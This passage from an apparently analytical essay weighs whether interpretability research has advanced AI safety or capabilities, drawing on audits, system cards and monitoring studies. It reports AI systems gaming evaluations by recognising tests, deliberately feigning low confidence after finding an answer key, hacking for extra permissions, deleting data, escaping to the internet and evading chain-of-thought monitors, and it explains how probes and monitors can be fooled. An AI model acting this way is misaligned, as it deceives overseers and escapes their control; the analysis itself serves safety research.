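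The silence is therefore only weak evidence that labs make no such use of interpretability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab has gained substantially from it, and that the public would have heard about such a gain one time in five. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate to

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70} \approx 0.26 .$$

The numbers are invented, but any estimate will move little as long as labs rarely reveal how they improve their models.

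The kind of openness now being proposed would not help much in finding out how far interpretability has made models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. An outsider could follow all three for years without learning whether a probe from the interpretability team had helped the company choose the next model's design. An evaluator embedded in the company could ask the people who chose it, though they may not remember where the idea came from.

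## How far interpretability has made models safer

Companies have good reason to publicise interpretability's safety benefits, so the public record of them is fuller than the record of its effects on capabilities, and probably more flattering. The case for net harm depends on those benefits being small. A real finding about a model's internals makes people safer only if someone learns something that ordinary testing would have missed, and then trains the model differently, guards against the fault or holds the model back.

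### The search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the Anthropic exercise that encouraged Amodei that year. The researchers trained a language model on made-up documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense.

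Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could study its weights and activations and search its training data, and all three worked out the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the answers, and did not work out the objective.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to trick the model into revealing what it was hiding. It is hard to say how much the autoencoders contributed, because the teams that could look inside the model also had the training data, and could find the made-up documents there by searching for the right words. A team could get ideas for search terms from a feature that responded to text about reward models, but also from an odd recipe. The comparison also rests on the failure of a single team. If access made no difference and one of four equally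 able teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

Real faults are probably harder to detect, since few developers train a model on documents that spell out the fault. Still, the exercise is good evidence that people can find a hidden goal without knowing beforehand what it is. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists extracting a hidden goal as one thing sparse autoencoders have been useful for.

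### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Later in 2025 Anthropic found a fault that nobody had planted. When it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. The perfect score was therefore almost no evidence of how the model would behave outside tests.

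A team led by Jack Lindsey tried to suppress the awareness by steering. The simplest version of the method needs only two prompts, which are alike except that one suggests a test and the other suggests real use. If $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the model's activations on the two prompts, the researchers compute

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v .$$

The difference $v$ should point in the direction that represents "this is a test". The researchers subtract a multiple of it, $\alpha v$, from the activations $h$ while the model runs on other prompts. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model still recognises the test, and if it is too large, the model's output becomes incoherent.

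Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8 per cent of the time when its awareness was partly suppressed. A vector from a single pair of prompts worked best. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although researchers had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

This is the clearest case of interpretability researchers correcting a false reassurance about a commercial model. But the model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8 per cent, because some of the awareness remained, or lower, because subtracting a vector can also disturb other things, perhaps including the model's caution. Google DeepMind's team considers it a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from the lost awareness and not from side effects. One way to check is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

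Removing a model's awareness that it is being tested may not always reveal worse behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The models' beliefs about the purpose of a test may explain part of the gap. For example, a model that thought a test was measuring persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

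### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used at least four kinds of interpretability tool in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Astral Codex Ten describes these tools.

Anthropic again had test results that looked suspiciously good, so its researchers built a probe for evaluation awareness. By this measure, Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers suppressed this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and to help with misuse. Its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

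A rough calculation helps to explain why the effect was so much smaller than Sonnet 4.5's. Imagine a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate $m$. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$r = (1-a)\,m .$$

With $a$ at 0.17, the tests show 83 per cent of the misbehaviour, so suppressing the awareness completely would raise the measured rate by only about a fifth. Such a model would have to recognise nearly every test to score 0 per cent, as Sonnet 4.5 did. The modest effect is therefore about what one would expect if the probe was accurate. But it could also mean that the probe missed much of the awareness and the steering failed to remove it. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the experiment cannot show whether the suppression removed 1 per cent of the awareness or all of it. Anthropic's more definitive remedy was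 to write less obvious tests.

The researchers also studied cases in which Mythos Preview tried to gain more permissions by hacking the computer it was running on. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active. Blocking the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was risky and hold back. Developers who blocked those features based on their labels alone, without testing the effect, would have made the model more dangerous.

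Another tool, the *activation verbaliser*, is a second language model that researchers train to describe activations in plain English. In one test, Mythos Preview accidentally found an answer key. According to the verbaliser, the model planned to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would "look suspicious", and excused itself on the grounds that the discovery was unintentional. The model then gave the right answer with low confidence. This is impressive because the description came from the activations, not from anything the model had written. But verbalisers make things up when they cannot interpret the activations, so a description is much more convincing when the model's behaviour matches it.

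The fourth tool measures directions that correspond to emotions. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that tempted Claude to blackmail an employee, strengthening a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely, and strengthening "calm" made it less likely. But in cases where Mythos Preview had done things like delete important data, the researchers found that positive emotions tended to make such acts more likely. Perhaps excitement about a plan makes its consequences count for less in the model's decisions.

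It is much less clear that findings like these have changed what companies do. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly help explain misbehaviour that Anthropic had already noticed. No developer appears to have announced that such a finding alone stopped a release or changed how it trained a model. The findings may still have had some influence, since release decisions draw on many results and companies seldom reveal which one was decisive. OpenAI is more explicit about behavioural evidence. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often a model's behaviour is flagged for misalignment, and uses this to help decide whether to continue or modify the training.

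OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire may provide a clearer test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November 2026, including Goodfire, which will embed interpretability researchers to analyse models' internals. The researchers' main task is to monitor and debug training runs, so their findings could reach the people in charge of a run in time to change it.

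### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The best-known disappointment in the field is a comparison that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025. It tested two detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts. One was an ordinary probe trained directly on the model's activations, and the other used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the second detector to do better on kinds of prompt missing from its training examples, because it would rely on recognisable concepts rather than accidents of the data. It did worse, while the ordinary probe was nearly perfect.

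A likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly. If $e$ is the part it misses, then $h = D(z) + e$, and a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot D(z) + w \cdot e .$$

A detector that works from the features $z$ cannot use the last term. If that term contains some of the evidence of harmful intent, the autoencoder has discarded it. The team sees no sign that this error is going away as the technique improves.

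Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at *unlearning* (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team had spent much of 2024 on them and now thinks it made significant tactical errors. It had judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations for a given level of sparsity, without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. Such scores can also mislead because a sparse autoencoder trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score much like one trained on a real model. Astral Codex Ten says that different teams mapping the same model found different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

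The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that models represent whether they can recall any facts about a person or place. When researchers already know what they want to detect, training a probe on examples of it works better. The team therefore cut back its work on autoencoders, which it thought had received far too much investment.

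In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. Each project now starts from a problem that matters for safety, and the researchers choose a task on today's models to measure their progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought. They can explore purely out of curiosity for about two weeks before they have to show results on such a task. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that would help if very powerful AI arrives in two to five.

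The team acknowledges that this is no longer really mechanistic interpretability. It still wants some researchers to pursue the ambitious version, which it calls one bet among several, but it thinks an additional researcher is more likely to do good by working on a practical problem with a modern model.

### Simple tools and deeper understanding

Researchers corrected Sonnet 4.5's score using two prompts and a subtraction, without needing to know which circuit recognised a test, or how. Google DeepMind's team says the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model and that the key result was an application rather than an explanation. The ordinary probe that beat the sparse autoencoder is even simpler. On this record, most of the practical benefit so far has come from basic tools, and the field's largest research programme has contributed less than its supporters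 hoped.

However, the basic tools depend on the fact that models often represent a concept as a direction, which people learned by studying activations. Researchers using these tools also have to notice when a direction does not do what its label suggests. Blocking features in Mythos Preview failed as a fix, for example, and the researchers understood why only after they asked what the model was using those features for. Google DeepMind's team similarly says that its staff's experience of testing hypotheses about strange behaviour carries over to other safety work. It is hard to tell how many years of circuit research it takes to gain that experience.

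One newer tool falls somewhere in between. The *Jacobian lens*, which Astral Codex Ten also describes, measures how a small change in the activations would alter a model's tendency to say a particular word. If $\ell(x_i)$ is the model's score for the word "France" on prompt $x_i$, then averaging over $N$ prompts gives the direction

$$v_{\text{France}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, \ell(x_i)}{\partial h} .$$

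Averaging over about a thousand prompts removes accidents of context, such as a text about the Napoleonic Wars in which "enemy" suggests France. When someone asks Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens detects "France", though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced "France" with another country, Claude gave that country's currency. They could therefore read an unstated step in the model's reasoning and show that the model depended on it. This required more than a pair of prompts, but much less than a full account of the network.

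### Cammarata's neurons

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were too mixed up to interpret. Nick Cammarata helped establish that view and now believes it was mostly a mistake. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), published on 15 October, begins with the examples that first persuaded researchers of the earlier view.

The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years this looked like proof that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw a V shape in all of them. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata found a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron that began by detecting "iy"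 came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He calls this spread from one meaning to neighbouring ones *recursive generalisation*.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that engineers had since made for other reasons, keeping the size and training data the same. He had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in the original's last layer, but 99 to 100 per cent of them were in the new version.

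For language models he relied on AI tools that help to judge what the contexts in which a neuron fires have in common. The preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B sorted each neuron's positive and negative poles roughly as follows:

| Finding | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

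Cammarata warns against relying on these numbers. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of jobs counted for it depends on how weak a response the auditor includes and whether they treat voyages as a separate job. He says he gave a figure partly because early readers felt lost when he took it out.

The figures for GPT-2 XL, an older model, allow a comparison over time. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of its 307,200 neurons. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sample is large enough, since the margin of error from random sampling is only

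$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04 ,$$

or four percentage points. The definition matters far more. In 2023 the test was whether an automated explanation was good enough, and the new one is whether a neuron's uses seem to belong together. Some of the rise surely reflects better tools, but nobody can say how much.

Cammarata's colleagues followed the essay with a more careful study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.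 When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, they reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron. A description as loose as "legal language" might pass the test even if the neuron responds only to one kind of clause in a lease. Guessing the neuron's activation on each token is a harder test and gives better evidence, but the guesses were good only when the neuron was strongly active.

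The finding that few neurons matter at a time also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has some 35 times as many neurons. Anyone tracing a single prediction therefore has more neurons to examine in a large model, even if each one is easy to understand.

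Neel Nanda worries that understanding some of what each neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to the field's original purpose, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody expected. Descriptions based on ordinary text may fail in just the unusual situations where a model becomes dangerous. This seems the most important gap in the work so far. If Cammarata is right, researchers can start studying a network without first training a second one to untangle it, and many investigations will become cheaper. Neither he nor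 his colleagues have yet used the neurons to catch a hidden aim that other methods missed, which would be much stronger evidence for safety than any percentage.

### Assessments at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a change similar to Google DeepMind's. For years its main goal was to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research into how models think and how their training generalises.

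Google DeepMind's team changed course partly because it was disappointed with the ambitious work. Lindsey considers demand a more important reason. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at it than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both developments make the need for monitors that read activations more urgent. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents need to be investigated, and explaining them often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

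This strengthens the argument from deception, since developers will need another source of evidence if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. But investigating an incident makes the next model safer only if knowing the cause helps developers find a remedy. The horizon of 6 to 18 months also suggests that the team no longer counts on fully understanding networks in time to help.

Paul Christiano is still pursuing deeper understanding, though he gives it modest odds of success. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) explains why he has gone back to run the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that works on the theory of alignment. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes superhuman at nearly everything. In his view, less ambitious interpretability helps people understand how training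 shapes a model or detect that it is misaligned. He considers this work important but doubts that developers would have a good response if they detected misalignment. They could put more effort into the existing methods, which might no longer work, or slow down, which he expects to become increasingly difficult.

Christiano sets a demanding standard for understanding. GPT-5.6 will solve most simple mathematics problems that he makes up at random, but nobody can work out its success rate by analysing how the model works instead of running it and counting. He adds that when a model fails, people cannot tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That seems too strong, because activations did reveal something in the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but it is fair if he means that activations do not reliably warn of faults that nobody anticipated.

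His organisation hopes to automatically find explanations that meet the standard and use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations. He puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. Including smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years of this work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, which he considers an exceptional amount for one small group to achieve. If the approach is going to fail, he expects the group has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

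Christiano acknowledged to a commenter on his post that there is a strong argument against working on a project like his own, because developers are not yet pushing existing methods to their limits and could make a takeover significantly less likely by pushing them much harder. The commenter doubted that these methods achieved much. As far as the commenter could tell, the recent cybersecurity incidents had happened at roughly similar rates with every company's models, although the companies differ greatly in how much they invest in alignment. The commenter also asked which methods of detecting misalignment had any chance of working on more powerful systems, and whether companies used any of them in production. The comparison of incident rates is rough, because companies also differ in how many agents they run and how closely they watch them, but fewer incidents would be the most direct sign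 that safety research was working.

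## Whether safety gains can be had without capability gains

So far interpretability has made models only a little more capable and a little safer. Lucius, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted for their 2023 post, thinks both effects are small because nobody understands networks very well yet. If he is right, researchers cannot increase one effect much without increasing the other.

### The claim that the two rise together

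Lucius thinks that alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who understood them that well would also see how to build much better ones. A comment under the post is almost certainly his too, since it sets the same test of rewriting a network by hand in C. The comment calls alignment and capabilities "all one tech tree" and compares them to reactors and bombs, which both depend on quantum mechanics. It also suggests that aiming a powerful AI at a chosen goal is harder than building one, so solving alignment would teach someone most of what they needed to build the AI.

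Some algebra shows what follows if the claim is exactly true. Let $s$ be the safety value of a project, and suppose its capability value is always $ks$, with the same $k$ for every project. If each unit of capability does harm $h$, the net value is

$$s - hks = s(1 - hk) .$$

A project that does nothing for capabilities then has $s = 0$, so it does nothing for safety either. If past projects had not helped capabilities, we could conclude only that their $s$ had been small, which would tell us little about future projects. But whether a project does more good than harm depends on $hk$, which is the same for every project. If $hk$ is below 1, the most revealing work is also the most worthwhile, even though it helps capabilities most.

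So the claim alone does not show that interpretability does net harm. Critics can reach that conclusion by adding a claim about timing. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, interpretability will probably reveal flaws in an AI's architecture before it reveals problems with the AI's aims. Each attempt at alignment would then give somebody nearby a few ideas for improving capabilities, and alignment would always lag behind.

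The claim that safety and capability value rise exactly in step does not fit the record very well. If it were true, the findings that helped designers most should also have helped auditors most. Induction heads guided the design of H3 and Hyena but seem to have played no part in the audits of commercial models. The subtraction that corrected Claude Sonnet 4.5's test score did not suggest a better design.

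Lucius accepts that some insights help one side a bit more, but he doubts that anyone could identify them in advance. The uses of induction heads were indeed hard to foresee. But it was much easier to guess that a detector of evaluation awareness would be more useful to auditors than to designers. Lucius could reply that all these findings are too shallow to test his claim, and they may be, but then there is little evidence for the claim either.

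### Reading a network and redesigning it

Casper observes that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them worse at their tasks. In a *bottleneck*, for example, a designer might force a bird classifier to identify a list of features of the bird's wings and beak, then name the species from those features alone. People can read the features it identifies, but the classifier cannot use any clue missing from the list. Casper gives model editing and some architectures as exceptions. Hobbhahn and Chan mention another, a design called SoLU that made networks somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Cammarata's retrained image classifier, which became easier to read as a side effect, may also be an exception.

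This trade-off does not address Lucius's worry about what people learn from reading a network as it is. Reading a network does not make it perform worse, and designers can use what they learn to build the next one. Casper's point is more reassuring about methods that simplify a network, but a company has little reason to adopt them if they make its product worse.

Detection is a better counterexample. OpenAI's monitoring system begins with probes that look for patterns in a model's activations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can review the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke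 into Hugging Face. In September, during a training run, it flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes.

The later layers may contribute more than the probes do. Still, such a probe can be very useful for safety while adding almost nothing directly to capabilities. It may add more indirectly, because a company that can catch runaway agents early can run more agents, and it can also use a probe's score as a reward in training.

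### Making interpretability pay

Some people would welcome capability gains from interpretability. One LessWrong user argues that companies will have a reason to build interpretable systems if those systems are worth more money, but that they will optimise away whatever legibility their models still have if interpretability never improves performance. For example, the user suggests, without much confidence, that if models work slightly better when their reasoning never appears as text, this will probably become the default.

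This argument works best when a company must keep understanding its model to keep the gain. Whether the gain originally came from understanding matters less. A lender that must explain its decisions, for example, has to keep using a model it can explain. But a company that learns from interpretability how to save computing power can keep using the method while making its next model less readable.

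Neel Nanda was interested in a case between these two, using interpretability to help train models on human feedback. In 2023 he thought this could easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and that researchers should practise it. He also wanted to know whether it would break interpretability techniques and make the remaining failures harder to notice.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a programme of this kind. In ordinary training, each example changes the weights in whatever way reduces the model's error, and the model may learn several things at once. Training on arithmetic written in pirate slang makes the model better at arithmetic and also more inclined to talk like a pirate. In *intentional design*, researchers use interpretability tools to see what the model would learn from an example, and then choose which parts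 it should learn.

Goodfire demonstrates this with a sparse autoencoder. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at token $t$, which gives the direction in which changing the activations would alter the error fastest. Let $d_f$ be the direction for feature $f$, and $z_{f,t}$ how active the feature is. Over $T$ tokens, the average

$$a_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t)$$

indicates how strongly the example affects that feature. In the pirate example, the arithmetic and pirate features both stand out, along with features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So".

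Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech. Goodfire looks for methods that avoid "fighting backprop", which means blocking something that training is still pushing the model to learn. It has methods that work for fairly simple behaviours. Eventually it wants a language model to watch the training and use written principles to decide what the main model should learn from each example.

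The safety benefit could be large, because models sometimes pick up bad general habits from data that looks harmless. But Goodfire also expects models to learn from fewer examples and to get a "dramatically better return to scale". A lab that only wanted a more powerful model would want both of these improvements. Goodfire says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence, but other companies could use published methods to build one.

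### The hallucination experiment

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea at Goodfire in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as law and biology. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked claims by searching the web, and the team trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

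1. One probe marks each factual claim in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the chance that it is false.
2. If the chance is high, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and write a suitable response.
3. Another probe estimates whether the response has dealt with the error. The team multiplies this estimate by scores for legibility and relevance to get the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning changes Gemma's weights so that it earns higher rewards.

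The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 came from inserting them while Gemma was still writing the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate. These figures depend on generating 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to choose among them. When the team gave the original Gemma the monitoring probes and inserted its corrections, false claims fell by roughly 30 per cent, so about half the benefit was available without training the model on its internal signals.

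The trained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more cautious. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU. The team used much the same Gemini-based procedure to label the training data and to judge the results. It checked many of the labels by hand, but any error that Gemini made consistently could still look like success.

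By those test scores, the experiment produced almost no capability spillover, but the method could produce much more. Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers cheaply. Prasad and colleagues offer a cheap reward for tasks without such a check. Over the first 300 training steps, the probes cost about $3,800 to run, while using Gemini to grade everything would have cost an estimated $344,000, or 90 times as much. A lab could try the same method on any skill that a model represents internally, including skills unrelated to safety.

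### Keeping the probe honest

The usual objection to training on a probe is that the model will learn to fool it. Suppose the model has weights $\theta$ and writes a text $x$, and the probe $p$ reads the model's own activations $h_\theta(x)$. The reward is then

$$r = p\big(h_\theta(x)\big) .$$

Training can raise $r$ by improving the text, but it can also rearrange the activations so that the probe gives the same bad text a better score. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights $\theta_0$ never change:

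$$r = p\big(h_{\theta_0}(x)\big) .$$

The model no longer gets any reward for rearranging its own activations. It could still write text that misleads the frozen copy, which is one reason the reward also depends on legibility and relevance.

The safeguard seems to have worked. When the team ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes picked out good corrections about as well as before training. The probes for false claims also still worked, although they caught only about 56 to 61 per cent of those claims. Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

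Hallucinations are also an easy case, because Gemini could check by web search whether the probes were still right, whereas nobody can look up whether a model has a hidden aim. If training taught a model to hide such an aim from a probe, the probe's readings would suggest that training had removed it, and there might be no other evidence to the contrary.

This would be especially harmful if auditors relied on the same probe. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that a weaker model could read a stronger one's chain of thought and catch it cheating on programming tasks, but they warned that training against such a monitor could teach a model to hide its intentions. A company that trained a model against its monitoring probes could weaken those probes in the same way.

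Goodfire accepts that using interpretability in training conflicts with Amodei's wish to keep it as a test set. It suggests using different tools for training and evaluation. Tools used in training have to run on little compute, while a company can use slow and thorough ones for a single examination before release. Goodfire would reserve tools such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals for that examination. It stresses that the plan is hypothetical and would need extensive testing.

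How well this works depends on whether the tools miss the same faults. Suppose each tool misses 20 per cent of faults, and training removes every fault the first tool detects. If the tools' errors are independent, the second will catch 80 per cent of the remaining faults. If the tools share assumptions, the second might catch only 30 per cent. Goodfire acknowledges that many of its tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts.

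A sensible compromise would be to train on internal signals only for faults that people can check in some other way, and to keep probes for deception out of training. That would allow work like the hallucination experiment but rule out some of the most ambitious uses of intentional design in alignment, where an independent check is hardest to find.

### Astra and the move away from written reasoning

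For several years GPT models became harder to understand as they became more capable. Then, as *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* recounts, models began to improve by writing out longer chains of thought, which people could read. For a time, a major source of new capabilities also made models easier to understand. OpenAI found that longer reasoning made its models easier to monitor, and that watching only their actions and final answers worked far less well than reading their chains of thought (OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*).

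Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, considered this lucky. He explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) that limits in their design force transformers to write out their reasoning on difficult problems, and that models were bad at suppressing information even when told to. He listed four things that could end this, including a shift to reasoning in activations.

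In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses *recurrent depth* in part of its network. An ordinary transformer passes its activations through each layer once before it produces a token. With recurrent depth, they go through one block of layers several times, and the model writes nothing between passes. If a network has $L$ layers and sends its activations $k$ times through a block of $b$ of them, the number of layer steps before each token is

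$$L + (k-1)\,b .$$

A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them four times takes 120 steps instead of 60 (these numbers are invented). A model can therefore do more of its reasoning where people could follow it only with tools that read activations.

Such designs are commercially attractive. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy. A column in Mint accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of starting a more dangerous race to gain this advantage.

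OpenAI confirms in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one set of tests, researchers told models to change how they wrote their reasoning. Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied on Astra's written reasoning, some of the fall may be because they missed more misbehaviour.

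It is less clear that recurrent depth is to blame. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak also attributed Astra's decline to greater intelligence. The test results give them some support, because models' control over their reasoning was already rising sharply before Astra.

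*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a later OpenAI study (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), reports that models reason better without written steps when they predict text better, and also after some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the study concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. Architecture is therefore only one of several possible causes of this difficulty, and avoiding recurrent depth would not be enough to keep models easy to monitor.

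OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company did not define the limit. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this.

Researchers may be able to recover some of the lost legibility. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ is informative about its output $Y$. They measure this by the mutual information

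$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. If a reader thinks two actions equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the model's reasoning makes one of them 90 per cent likely, it falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has provided 0.53. The method does not need a monitor, so it gives the model no direct reason to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and all three improved. Reasoning that predicts what a model will do may still leave out why, but a monitor can often act on the prediction alone.

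For now, the strongest commercial models seem to be moving away from legible reasoning, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations instead. But good activation monitors could make this problem worse, because a company that trusted them would be more willing to adopt an efficient design whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, fears that other companies will go further than OpenAI and wants an industry standard for legible reasoning. That standard would have to cover even companies that believed their monitors made written reasoning unnecessary.

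## Where an insight goes when it is found inside a lab

The balance between safety and capabilities also depends on who hears about a finding. Suppose an interpretability team at a frontier lab finds the foundational insight from the earlier example, a rule about superposition that helps auditors and also cuts the computing power needed for an equally good model by a third. The people who train the lab's models will probably hear about it first, and the public last, if at all.

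### The colleagues who train the models

A researcher usually needs permission to publish a result but not to tell a colleague about it. The training team would welcome the result, the researcher would get some credit, and anyone who owns shares in the company would gain from a better product. A manager who cared mainly about safety might also approve, reasoning that the company could use any computing power it saved for safety tests.

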